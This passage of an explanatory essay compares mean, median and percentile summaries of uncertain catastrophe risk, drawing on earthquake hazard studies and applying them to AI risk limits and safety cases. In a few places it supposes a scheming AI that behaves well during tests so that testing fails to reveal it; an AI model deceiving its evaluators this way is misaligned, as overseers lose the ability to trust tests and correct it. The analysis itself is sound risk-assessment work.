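|---|---|---|
| Removes all risk under every theory | 2.73 | Yes |
| Halves the risk under every theory | 1.37 | Yes |
| Removes all risk under theory E and has no effect under the others | 1.80 | Yes |
| Removes all risk under A to D and has no effect under E | 0.93 | No |
| Removes all risk under A to C and has no effect under D or E | 0.23 | No |

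A precaution that fails only under theory E has a 97% probability of working, but it isn't worth its price. The mean risk is 2.73% in every row, so the buyer cannot use it to choose between precautions. However, a small effect under theory E would make the precaution that works under A to D worth buying. If it also removed 4% of the risk under E, it would prevent an expected loss of slightly more than 1.

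This matters for AI because a theory may imply a high risk on the grounds that ordinary safeguards would do little if it were true. Testing can reveal the bad habits of a system that is a kludge, but a schemer would have reason to behave well during the same tests. Someone who takes schemers seriously will have a high mean estimate of risk, yet may place little value on more such testing. They might greatly value research into methods that would work on a schemer.

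The premise that every catastrophe causes the same loss can also be false. If theory D described a disaster from which people recovered, with a loss of 10 instead of 100, its contribution to the expected loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.07. The analyst would then have to average the product of risk and loss. This is a small change, and it does not affect the argument against the median.

### When the weights are guesses

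A more serious objection is that nobody knows the right weights. An analyst might have little reason to give theory E a weight of 3% rather than 1% or 5%.

The usual reply is that uncertainty about the weights averages out in the same way as uncertainty about the theories. Suppose the analyst thinks that 1% and 5% are equally good weights for theory E, and scales the other weights so that the total is 100%. The mean risk is 1.55% with the lower weight and 3.91% with the higher one. The average of the two is 2.73%, which is also the mean risk with a weight of 3%. The expected loss depends only on the average weights, so uncertainty about the weights doesn't change it.

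The arithmetic is correct, but it needs probabilities for the possible weights, and these may be no easier to justify than the weights. Zanetti makes this criticism of earthquake studies. Historical records of rare events often cover a few centuries, but fully testing the models would take thousands of years of data. If experts cannot form a precise probability for the hazard, it is unclear why they could form one for each model of it.

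Zanetti considers several defences of precise weights. One is that they report the experts' own degrees of belief, which can be precise even if the data are scarce. Zanetti answers that the evidence may not justify such precise beliefs. Another defence is that the weights express vaguer judgements as numbers. But an analyst who has to turn "unlikely" into a number has some freedom in choosing it. In the example, the choice between 1% and 5% for theory E changes the mean by a factor of 2.5.

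Whether the weight given to theory E changes the decision depends on the price of the precaution. At a price of 1, the analyst should buy complete protection with either weight. At a price of 2, the analyst should buy it if theory E has a weight of 5%, but not if it has a weight of 1%. The average weight of 3% favours buying, but only because the analyst has treated the two guesses as equally likely.

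Zanetti prefers to let experts give probability ranges, with more confidence in the wider ranges. Decision-makers would then use a wider range when more is at stake. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have similarly moved towards verbal levels of confidence that are not meant as probabilities.

Ranges do not remove the guesswork either. Suppose experts will say only that theory E has a weight between zero and 6%. The mean risk is then somewhere between 0.96% and 4.51%, so complete protection at a price of 1 may or may not be worth buying, and the decision-maker needs a further rule to choose. One rule that Zanetti mentions is to choose the option with the best worst case, which here means buying, because a loss of 1 is better than an expected loss of 4.51. The decision then depends on the upper end of the range, and 6% is as much a guess as 3% was. The range does,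 however, show the decision-maker how much depends on the guess.

Zanetti also objects that an average can misrepresent what experts believe. Eleven models in a recent Italian study put the yearly number of magnitude 4.5 earthquakes in the region between about 3 and 17, with a weighted average of 5.7. The experts' two favourite models gave about 4.75 and 6.1. Zanetti thinks that experts who trust those two models believe the number is close to one figure or the other, not halfway between them.

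This is a good reason to publish the whole spread, but a weaker reason to avoid acting on the mean. The expected-loss argument does not depend on the mean being the true risk on any theory, and none of the five theories in the example gives the mean risk of 2.73%.

### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Jones applies cost-benefit reasoning to the whole economy. Jones starts from the value that American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person (about $85,000).

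The model has a single risk of extinction at the end of a period, usually ten years. If society spends a share x of its gross domestic product (GDP) on safety throughout the period, the risk is:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without spending, and φ is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove. The number α sets how quickly spending removes that share. In Jones's main case, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones gives no value to future generations in this calculation.

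The removable part of the risk matters more than the total. Jones derives a rough test for whether to spend anything, which multiplies three numbers:

- the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate (0.5);
- the length of the period in years (10);
- the value of the lives that the removable risk puts in danger, measured in years of GDP (0.6).

The product is 3, and spending is worthwhile when the product is above 1. If φ were five times smaller, the product would be 0.6 and the best policy would be to spend nothing, even though the total risk would still be 1%.

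Jones then allows for uncertainty by drawing 10 million sets of parameters at random and finding the best level of spending for each. The initial risk, for example, varies evenly between zero and 2%, and φ between zero and 1. The best level averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in 33.1% of the draws and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%.

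The average of the best spending levels under each theory is different from the best level for someone who is uncertain. In each draw, Jones calculates what society should spend if it knows the parameters, but a real government must choose one level without knowing them. In the five-theory example, complete protection at a price of 1 breaks even under theory C and is worth more than its price only under theories D and E, which have a combined weight of 0.10. Average recommended spending is therefore 0.10, but an analyst who does not know which theory is true should spend 1.

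Jones's model can also give a single answer under uncertainty. The government should keep spending until the cost of a little more equals the average benefit over all the possible parameters. With the period fixed at ten years and the other parameters spread over Jones's ranges, this comes to about 12% of GDP. This suggests that the average of the draws, 8.1%, understates what the expected-loss argument would recommend on Jones's assumptions, though the comparison is approximate because Jones also varies the period between 5 and 20 years.

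Those assumptions are the weak point. Jones chose the ranges, and there is little evidence about how much a given amount of money would reduce the risk. The formula also assumes that spending cannot increase the risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten) thinks this is a real danger, because many people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it.

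In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asks whether society should minimise expected loss at all when the probabilities are so uncertain. The alternative Lashkari raises is to choose the action with the best worst case over a set of possible probabilities. With Jones's ranges, this rule would mean spending nothing, although it may sound more cautious than acting on the mean. The worst case is an initial risk of 2% that spending can barely reduce, so any money spent on safety would be a pure loss.

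## The median: stable, hard to manipulate, and blind to minorities

The expected-loss argument favours the mean, but one person's extreme figure can dominate it. The median largely prevents this because it depends on how much weight lies on each side of it, not how far away that weight is.

Suppose seven experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The median is 1% and the mean is 2.7%. If the last expert changes 10% to 100%, the mean rises to 15.6% and the median stays at 1%. The median remains between 0.5% and 1% whatever figure that expert gives.

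DOE judged the median curves to be the most stable results of both the LLNL and EPRI earthquake studies, so it built its pseudo-mean on them. But a stable number is not necessarily the right one to act on. *Treatment of Uncertainty* points out that the SSHAC report mentions the median's stability but gives no clear rationale for preferring the median.

An older argument for the median comes from voting. In a letter about a guessing competition, Galton (1907) argued that a group's verdict must be the median because a majority would reject any other estimate as too high or too low. He objected that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in *Statistical Investigations*).

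### Why exaggeration does not pay

People can also give extreme figures on purpose. Suppose three experts believe the risk is 1%, 5% and 30%, and each wants the group's figure to be as close as possible to their own. If all three report their beliefs honestly, the mean is 12% and the median is 5%.

If the group uses the mean, the third expert can report 84% instead of 30%, which brings the mean to 30%. The other two can respond by reporting zero, and the third can answer with 90%. Nobody can then gain by changing their report. The group's figure is 30%, although two of the three experts think the risk is 5% or less.

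If the group uses the median, the third expert gains nothing by reporting 84%, because the median stays at 5%. That expert could only lower the median, by reporting less than 5%, which would move it further from 30%. The first expert could only raise it, by reporting more than 5%, and the second already has the figure they want. So no expert can do better by lying, whatever the others report. Economists call such a rule strategy-proof.

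The result holds under these conditions:

- the possible figures lie on a single line, such as the line from 0% to 100%;
- each person has one favourite figure, and likes other figures less the further they lie from it on either side (economists call such preferences "single-peaked");
- each person reports only their favourite.

When preferences are single-peaked, the median favourite also beats any alternative in a majority vote. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, credit this result to Black (1948). They add that it does not extend to choices with more than one dimension, as when a panel has to agree on both the probability of a catastrophe and its likely date.

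Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified every rule that is strategy-proof, treats people equally and is efficient, meaning that no other figure would suit some people better and nobody worse. Each rule adds some fixed ballots to the real ones, fewer than the number of people, and takes the median of them all. With three experts, there can be up to two fixed ballots, as in these examples.

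| Fixed ballots | All ballots in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1%, 5%, 30% | 5% |
| Two at 0% | 0%, 0%, 1%, 5%, 30% | 1% |
| Two at 10% | 1%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% | 10% |
| Two at 100% | 1%, 5%, 30%, 100%, 100% | 30% |

The rule in the last row always selects the highest estimate. Nobody has a reason to exaggerate under that rule either, but one person who sincerely holds an extreme view can set the group's figure. Strategy-proofness is therefore a reason to reject the mean, but not a reason to prefer the median to other percentiles.

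*Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) models how exaggeration can reduce welfare when a government asks citizens how dense a road network they want, on a scale from 0 to 1. The government wants to maximise total welfare, so it would build the mean density if it knew what everyone truly wanted. But if it announces that it will build the mean of the answers, people exaggerate. When all of them want a fairly sparse network, they may all answer zero, and the government builds nothing, which is less than anyone wants. In simulations, the median gave higher expected welfare than the mean at every population size, and its advantage was larger in small groups.

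The model assumes that wishes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the true mean and median tend to be close. Estimates of AI risk can span several powers of ten, and with such a lopsided spread, the median of honest answers may be far from the mean. The gain in honesty might not make up for that difference.

Strategy-proofness concerns the figure people want the group to adopt, which may not be the figure they believe. An expert who thinks the risk is 0.5% but wants a regulator to see 2% can report 2% under either rule. The median also doesn't stop anyone from filling a panel with allies. In a single analyst's logic tree, strategy-proofness doesn't apply, because the branches are theories and have no preferences about the result.

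Strategy-proofness matters more when the branches come from people, as they did in LLNL's study, where experts gave ranges of uncertainty instead of single figures. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) extends strategy-proofness to experts who report whole probability distributions.

### A minority of 49%

Suppose an analyst gives 51% weight to a theory on which the risk is 0.01%, and 49% weight to a theory on which it is 50%. The median risk is 0.01%. The mean is 0.51 × 0.01% + 0.49 × 50%, or about 24.5%.

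If a catastrophe costs 100 units, the expected loss is 24.5 units, but an analyst who used the median would refuse to pay even 1 unit to prevent it. The median would still be 0.01% if the second theory implied certain catastrophe. Galton's majority argument would still apply, since 51% of the weight counts against any figure above 0.01%, but the majority theory is only slightly more likely to be true than its rival.

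The median is also unstable in this example. Few people could say whether a theory of AI behaviour deserves a weight of 49% or 51%, yet moving two points of weight from the first theory to the second raises the median from 0.01% to 50%, a factor of 5,000. The same change raises the mean by one percentage point, to 25.5%.

The median is little affected by changes in the extreme figures, but it can be very sensitive to changes in the weights, especially when there is a wide gap between the figures in the middle of the distribution. In the earthquake studies, thousands of hazard curves filled the middle, so a small shift in weight moved the median only to a neighbouring curve. Theories of AI behaviour may instead fall into two groups with almost nothing between them, in which case a small shift in weight could move the median from one group to the other.

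*Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 1986) describes the median as the best prediction of an uncertain quantity when the penalty for an error is proportional to its size. (The mean is best when the penalty is proportional to the square of the error.) In this example, the median is only slightly better than 50% as a prediction. Predicting the median risk of 0.01% gives an average error of 24.5 percentage points, compared with 25.5 for predicting 50%.

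### Adding up separate dangers

Medians do not generally add, as the example of three plant faults in the argument for the mean showed. The same problem arises when an analyst divides AI catastrophe into kinds. Suppose there are two kinds, loss of control and deliberate misuse, and three rival theories.

| Theory | Weight | Risk from loss of control | Risk from misuse | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
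| Systems seek power | 0.30 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Systems obey anyone | 0.30 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Systems are safe | 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Median** | | **0%** | **0%** | **10%** |
| **Mean** | | **3%** | **3%** | **6%** |

For each danger, 70% of the weight is on zero risk, so the median is zero. But 60% of the weight is on theories under which one danger or the other is real, so the median of the total risk is 10%. If two regulators were each responsible for one danger and used the median, both would report no risk.

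The sum of the medians can also be too high. Suppose two dangers each have a 10% risk under theories with 60% of the weight and no risk under the rest, and theories with 20% of the weight assign a risk to both. Each median is 10%, so the medians add up to 20%. But the total risk is 10% under theories with 80% of the weight and 20% under the rest, so its median is only 10%.

Financial analysts have the same difficulty with "value at risk", a percentile of a distribution of losses. Rostek recounts the criticism by Artzner and colleagues that value at risk is not sub-additive, meaning the figure for two investments held together can exceed the sum of their separate figures. An analyst who uses the median therefore has to combine the dangers within each theory before taking the median. Even then, the result depends on which dangers the analyst includes.

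### Ranking options by a quantile of outcomes

There is a theory of rational choice that does rank options by a median or another quantile. ("Quantile" is another word for percentile, usually written as a fraction, so the median is the 0.5 quantile.) Manski proposed the rule as a model of rational behaviour, and Rostek worked out a set of axioms that are equivalent to it. A person who follows it:

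1. lists the possible outcomes of each option from worst to best, with their probabilities;
2. adds up the probabilities, starting from the worst outcome, until the total reaches the chosen quantile;
3. picks the option with the best outcome at that point.

A quantile of 0 means comparing the worst possible outcomes, and a quantile of 1 means comparing the best. The lower the quantile, the more the person tries to avoid bad outcomes.

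The rule assumes that a person can assign probabilities and rank the outcomes, but it does not use how much better one outcome is than another. Rostek sees this as an advantage for outcomes such as careers or online ratings, which have an order but no natural distances between them. She also cites a proof by Chambers that quantiles are essentially the only criteria that rely on ranks alone and never penalise an option for offering better chances.

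The rule's drawback is that it leaves out a great deal of information. Suppose someone who ranks options by the median can bet on an event with a probability of 0.3 or on one with a probability of 0.2, for the same prize. The median outcome of both bets is "no prize", so the person is indifferent between them. Manski thinks the rule produces too many ties, and suggests breaking them with a second quantile, then a third, and so on. Rostek advises against the rule where the spread of outcomes is a concern.

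The spread matters to anyone deciding about catastrophes. In the 51/49 example, suppose again that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and that a precaution would remove all the risk for a loss of 1 unit. Without the precaution, the probability of catastrophe is 24.5%, so the median loss is 0. With the precaution, the loss is 1. A person who ranks options by their median outcome would refuse the precaution, even if the catastrophe were a million times worse. They would take it only if the probability of catastrophe reached 50%.

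A more cautious person could use the 0.01 quantile. They would buy the precaution, even at a price of 99, whenever the probability of catastrophe was at least 1%, but would pay nothing for it at 0.9%. In this two-outcome case, the rule amounts to a limit on the mean risk across the theories.

Acting on the median risk, which is a quantile of risk figures, differs from acting on a quantile of outcomes. Someone who multiplies the median risk by the loss averages over chance within each theory but takes a median across the theories. The axioms for quantiles of outcomes do not directly support this mixture.

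The two procedures differ because quantiles, in Manski's phrase, "do not iterate". Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.6 and a risk of 40%, and another has a weight of 0.4 and a risk of 100%. The overall probability of catastrophe is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 100%, or 64%, so the median outcome is a catastrophe. Taking the median within each theory first gives no catastrophe under the first theory and a catastrophe under the second. Because the first theory has most of the weight, the median across the theories is then no catastrophe. The mean is 64% whether the analyst averages in one stage or two.

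A defender of the median risk could treat the expected loss under each theory as the outcome and rank options by the median of those losses. This would be a consistent quantile rule, but the ranking would change if the analyst reclassified uncertainty about which theory is true as chance within a single theory.

### Describing opinion and guiding action

When most members of a group give figures close to the median, it represents the typical view and no single member can distort it much, so it is a reasonable headline figure for a survey. It describes the 51/49 split badly, because almost half the weight is on a figure 5,000 times higher. A reader would learn more from the two risks and their weights.

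The median is a safe basis for decisions when the mean would lead to the same decision, or when analysts know roughly how far the mean lies above it, as DOE assumed for its pseudo-mean. A committee whose members might exaggerate could also use the median to agree on figures such as the weight of each theory, and then calculate the mean risk from those weights.

An extreme figure that looks like a mistake is harder to handle. AI researchers have nothing like the earthquake records, so they cannot easily tell a mistake from a correct minority view.

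An analyst who suspects a mistake in a theory can lower its weight instead of switching to the median. If the analyst in the 51/49 example cuts the high-risk theory's weight from 49% to 4.9% and gives the rest to its rival, the mean falls from 24.5% to about 2.5%. The median is still 0.01%, but the precaution that costs 1 unit would now prevent an expected loss of about 2.5 units, so it would still be worth taking.

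## Upper percentiles and risk limits with a stated confidence

If the median risk is just below a limit, the analyst may be only slightly more than 50% confident that the true risk is below it too. A regulator who wants more confidence can use the higher percentile that matches it. For example, to be 85% confident that a system meets a risk limit, the regulator checks that the 85th percentile of the combined distribution is at or below the limit. "Confidence" here means the total weight of the theories under which the system meets the limit.

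Zanetti, citing the seismologists Abrahamson and Bommer, says that earthquake engineers who use a percentile in this way usually take the 85th or 90th.

### Belief in models and frequencies of earthquakes

Abrahamson and Bommer (2005) object that the mean mixes frequency with belief. The hazard on a branch is the frequency with which strong shaking would occur if that model were right, and the weight expresses belief in the model. The mean is the sum of each hazard times its weight, so it may not match the frequency under any model. A percentile keeps frequency and belief separate. In the five-theory example, an analyst can say with 90% confidence that the risk is at most 1%, where the 90% is belief and the 1% is risk.

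Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva illustrate a similar objection with five biased coins in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis). Tim has two coins, which land heads 30% and 40% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If somebody picks a boy at random before every toss, and then one of his coins at random, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run.

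A logic tree describes a different game, in which somebody picks one coin at the start and keeps tossing it. The long-run frequency of heads is then 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, but never 54%. Earthquake hazard is like this second game, because a site has one true hazard however many models seismologists propose. Marzocchi and colleagues conclude that the mean is not the true hazard and represents the spread no better than the median does. They prefer to report the whole distribution, which indicates where the true hazard probably lies.

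The spread is needed for testing. If 100 tosses of the chosen coin gave 70 heads, a tester who compared this only with the mean of 54% would reject the analysis, even though two of its five coins have a 70% chance of heads.

For a single toss, however, the two games are equivalent. A bet that pays 100 on heads is worth 54 in both. The games differ only over several tosses. The chance of two heads in a row is 29% if somebody picks a new coin for each toss and 33% if they keep the same one.

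The same distinction matters for AI if one theory is true of every system. Suppose developers release ten systems with the risks in the five-theory example, and nobody learns anything between releases. If each system had an independent risk of 2.73%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 24%. If the same unknown theory applies to all ten, the chance is only 9.8%, because the catastrophes are concentrated under the high-risk theories. A regulator can still act on the mean, but has to calculate the combined risk of all ten systems under each theory before averaging.

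### Musson's reply

Musson (2005), in *Against fractiles*, argued against using percentiles. According to Marzocchi and colleagues, Musson and other defenders of the mean hold that percentiles throw away the probabilities, and that the mean hazard simply is the hazard. Like the expected-loss argument, this position treats the weights as probabilities.

An 85th percentile gives 85% confidence only if the weights measure how likely the theories are, so one cannot defend the percentile by denying that the weights are probabilities. Zanetti, citing Musson, points out that engineers who use percentiles also assume that experts can express the weights as precise probabilities.

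Critics of the mean also object that the branches of real logic trees overlap and leave gaps. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that engineers can eliminate these problems. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, answers that they are an obstacle only for someone who thinks a branch represents a model as "true". Some analysts instead read a branch's weight as the probability that its model is the one that should be used. An AI researcher who reads weights this way could give weight to the kludge theory without believing that any system is purely a kludge.

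Marzocchi and colleagues instead treat the branches as a sample of the models that experts might reasonably hold, and use the sample to estimate a wider distribution. A percentile of that distribution can be higher than the risk on any branch, so the method partly allows for models that nobody has written down. But the sample has to be unbiased, which would be hard to show for theories of AI behaviour, since many come from people who were already worried about AI or already sceptical of such worries.

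Percentiles do have one mathematical advantage over the mean, which is that they come out the same whether the engineer summarises the hazard at a given level of shaking or the shaking at a given hazard. Bommer and Scherbaum raise this choice, and it changes the mean. Suppose one model has a weight of 0.90 and puts the shaking with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of being exceeded at 0.2g, while a second has a weight of 0.10 and puts it at 0.8g. The weighted average of the two accelerations is 0.26g. But if the hazard falls with acceleration as steeply as Cornell assumed for his pseudo-mean, the mean hazard is 1 in 10,000 at 0.42g. "The mean" is therefore ambiguous until the engineer says what to average. The 85th percentile is 0.2g either way, but it would still be 0.2g however severe the second model's estimate was.

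### Rewarding owners who study their sites

Engineers also have a practical argument for high percentiles. *Impact of Site Response Epistemic Uncertainty* (Gregor, Hashemi and Ostadan, 2018), a paper from the engineering company Bechtel, starts from the principle that knowing less about a site should raise the estimated hazard, so that an owner who pays for a soil survey can expect a cheaper design. The paper shows that the mean estimate can instead fall when less is known about the site.

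This is because soil amplifies shaking most strongly at particular frequencies. In an invented example, an engineer knows that the soil triples the shaking at one of three frequencies (2, 4 or 8 cycles per second) and leaves it unchanged at the other two. The engineer does not know which frequency is amplified and gives each possibility a weight of one third. A survey then finds that it is 4 cycles per second.

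| Amplification used in the design | 2 cycles | 4 cycles | 8 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, before the survey | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 84th percentile, before the survey | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Either summary, after the survey | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the design requirement is based on the mean, the survey raises it at 4 cycles from 1.67 to 3, so an owner whose equipment is sensitive to that frequency would face a lower requirement by skipping the survey. If it is based on the 84th percentile, the survey lowers the requirement at two frequencies and raises it at none.

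Gregor and colleagues examined the effect in calculations for the Hatch nuclear plant that varied the stiffness of the soil and how quickly it absorbs vibration. Changing the number of soil profiles from three to five made little difference to the mean shaking. At the 84th percentile, the analysis that represented more site-specific data gave weaker shaking. The calculations cover one site, so they show that the effect can happen but not how common it is.

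To avoid making every plant more expensive, they propose calculating the 84th percentile of the shaking estimates at every site, then multiplying it by a factor that brings a well-studied site back down to its mean. Suppose the estimates follow a lognormal distribution, and the standard deviation of their natural logarithms is 0.3 at a well-studied site and 0.6 at a poorly studied one. A factor of 0.775 returns the first site to its mean, about 1.05 times its median. With the same factor, the owner of the second site must design for 1.41 times the median, rather than 1.20 times under a mean rule, as a penalty for not investigating the site better.

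The incentive is weaker than it looks because using percentiles can reward a narrower range than the evidence justifies. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas observe that stating more uncertainty generally leads to a higher estimate of earthquake shaking and a more expensive design, so an owner has a reason to prefer analysts who sound confident. Reviewers can use their comparison of thirty studies to spot an unusually narrow range, but Aldama-Bustos and Douglas warn that analysts may then anchor on earlier studies instead of thinking about their own site.

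The incentive can also reverse. If the soil in the invented example could amplify shaking at any one of ten frequencies, with equal weights, 90% of the weight at each frequency would be on no amplification. The 84th percentile of the amplification factor would then be 1 at every frequency, even though the engineer knows that the soil triples the shaking at one of them. A survey to find that frequency could only raise the requirement.

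The five-theory example is similar. The most valuable result would be proof that theory E is false, which would lower the mean from 2.73% to 0.96%. The 85th percentile would stay at 1% and the 95th at 10%, so a developer regulated by either percentile would get no credit for the experiment. A developer regulated by the mean shouldn't expect to gain either, because there is a 3% chance that the experiment shows E to be true, which would raise the mean to 60%, and the average over the two results is still 2.73%. A regulator who wants developers to do the experiment may have to require it.

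### When 85% confidence is laxer than the mean

Suppose a regulator sets a risk limit of 2% and applies it to the five-theory system.

| Summary compared with the limit | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | Allow |
| 85th percentile | 1% | Allow |
| Mean | 2.73% | Forbid |
| 95th percentile | 10% | Forbid |

Here, a rule that requires 85% confidence allows a system that a rule using the average would forbid, even though it sounds more cautious. The 85th percentile falls at theory C, so it does not reflect how high the risk is under theories D and E, which supply about 91% of the mean. If both implied certain catastrophe, the mean would rise to 10.2%, but the 85th percentile would still be 1%.

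A high percentile can also be stricter than the mean. If a single theory with a weight of 0.06 implied a risk of 10%, and the rest of the weight were on no risk, the mean would be 0.6% and the 95th percentile 10%. With a risk limit between those two figures, the system would be allowed under the mean but forbidden under the 95th percentile.

Which rule is stricter depends on how spread out the distribution is. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas mention an easy way to compare the rules, which is to find the percentile at which the mean lies. In a lognormal distribution, that percentile depends only on the ratio of the 84th percentile to the median.

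| 84th percentile divided by median | Percentile at which the mean lies |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 60th |
| 2.7 | 69th |
| 7.4 | 84th |
| 20 | 93rd |
| 55 | 98th |

An 85th-percentile rule is stricter than a mean rule in the first three rows, though only slightly in the third, and laxer in the last two. Engineers who learnt the rule on narrow distributions could reasonably consider it the cautious choice. For AI, the lower rows are the better guide, because rival theories can imply risks that differ by several powers of ten. The five-theory example behaves much like those rows, although it is not lognormal. Its 85th percentile is ten times its median, and its mean lies at the 90th percentile.

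### How 99% confidence can leave a 1% risk

Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues derived a related result for software that has to work on demand, such as a program that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the program's probability of failure is at most 1 in 10,000 per demand. That claim still allows a mean probability of failure of about 1%, which is about 100 times that limit.

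1. The assessor has 99% of the weight on failure probabilities between zero and 1 in 10,000. The mean is highest if all of this weight is at the top of the range.
2. The claim does not restrict the other 1% of the weight. The mean is highest if the program is then certain to fail.
3. In that worst case, the mean is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010099, or about 1 in 99.

In general, if the assessor's doubt is x and the claimed bound is y, the mean can be as high as x + y − xy. When the doubt is much larger than the bound, the doubt almost entirely determines this maximum. With 99% confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000, the mean could be as high as 1.01%. Tightening the bound to 1 in a million would lower that only to 1.00%, whereas raising confidence in the original bound to 99.9% would lower it to 0.11%. To guarantee a mean of at most 1 in 10,000 using a bound of 1 in 20,000, the assessor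 would need 99.995% confidence in the bound.

A limit on the mean also limits every percentile, and this guarantee is more useful than those in the other direction. If the mean risk is at most 0.1%, the 95th percentile must be below 2%. Otherwise more than 5% of the weight would be on risks of at least 2%, which alone would push the mean above 0.1%. A regulator who limits only a percentile may do very little to limit the mean.

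Certain failure is an extreme assumption that an assessor may be able to rule out. If the failure probability could not be above 1% even in the doubtful cases, the worst-case mean would be about 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. Testing can also lower the worst-case mean. Suppose the program works correctly on 1,000 independent demands that are typical of real use. This rules out certain failure, and if the failure probability were 10%, the tests would almost surely have included at least one failure. Even with the 1% of doubt placed wherever it raises the mean most, the mean falls to about 1.04 in 10,000.

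This remedy depends on the tests resembling real use. A scheming AI would probably pass all 1,000 tests anyway, so the passes would do little to lower the weight on the theory that the system is scheming. The doubt that remains after testing may be concentrated on the theories under which testing is least informative. If so, a developer who reports 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1% should also describe the risk in the remaining 5%, because the mean could still be as high as 5.1%.

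### Whether AI risk limits name a summary

A risk limit is incomplete unless it specifies which summary of the estimates must meet it. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The example does not specify how to obtain one likelihood from rival estimates. The paper recommends that companies use such limits to help choose capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, and base most decisions on those thresholds because the risks are hard to estimate reliably.

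Companies have mostly set thresholds for capabilities rather than limits on the probability of harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It gives no maximum probability for that harm, so it does not need to specify a mean or a percentile. But the choice of summary can still affect whether safeguards are judged sufficient, since an official who thinks mainly about the most likely theory may accept safeguards that an official who averages over all the theories would reject.

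Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), developers who sign the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk and add a safety margin. They may express a risk estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. The code does not specify which point on the distribution to compare with the criteria, so two developers with identical distributions could reach opposite decisions and both comply.

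Quantitative models supply the distributions. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI models nine kinds of cyberattack, asks experts how AI would change each step, and combines their estimates by random simulation. The models can help policymakers set risk limits but do not include a limit, so whoever sets one must still choose which summary of the distribution to use.

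Developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk (2025) makes an argument of this kind about its model Claude Opus 4, concluding that the risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe is very low but not completely negligible. The report gives no numerical limit and doesn't say whether "very low" describes a mean, a median or a percentile. In the five-theory example, "very low" could describe the median or, to a tolerant reader, the mean.

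Nuclear regulators treat the comparison as a subject in its own right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* covers how to interpret uncertainty when comparing estimates with acceptance criteria, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) also requires safety margins and several layers of defence, so that a plant's safety does not rest on the estimate alone. (PRA is probabilistic risk assessment.)

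In *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel proposed calculating a separate mean for each expert, averaged over all the theories that the expert considers, and showing decision-makers how those means vary. An AI regulator who wants a percentile could adapt this by requiring that 85% of the experts' means lie below the limit. Relabelling ignorance as chance would not change any of the means, so this percentile avoids the main weakness of the usual kind. The panel regarded the variation between experts as only a stand-in for how the estimate might change in future, and found it not entirely satisfactory because new evidence may prove all of today's experts wrong. The requirement could also be met however high the estimates of up to 15% of the experts were, so the regulator would still need to look at the mean across all the experts.

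## Averaging experts' odds and averaging over theories

Suppose an official asks two experts for the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, and one answers 1% and the other 90%. The arithmetic mean is 45.5%. Many forecasters would average the odds on a logarithmic scale instead, which gives about 23%.

Combining two experts' answers differs from calculating the mean risk across theories. Each expert has already weighed the theories to reach a single figure, and each may know something the other does not. But in a logic tree, only one branch is right. There is some evidence that averaging odds is a good way to combine people's judgements. One much-discussed estimate of AI risk also used this method to average over possible worlds, where it can make a risk look several times smaller than it is.

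### The geometric mean of odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. To find the geometric mean of odds:

1. Turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p).
2. Multiply the odds together and take the nth root, where n is the number of forecasts. If the forecasts have unequal weights that sum to 1, raise each of the odds to the power of its weight and multiply the results.
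3. Turn the answer, o, back into a probability, o/(1 + o).

For forecasts of 1% and 90%, the odds are 1/99 and 9. Their product is 0.0909, and its square root is 0.3015. Converting these odds back to a probability gives 0.3015/1.3015, or about 23%.

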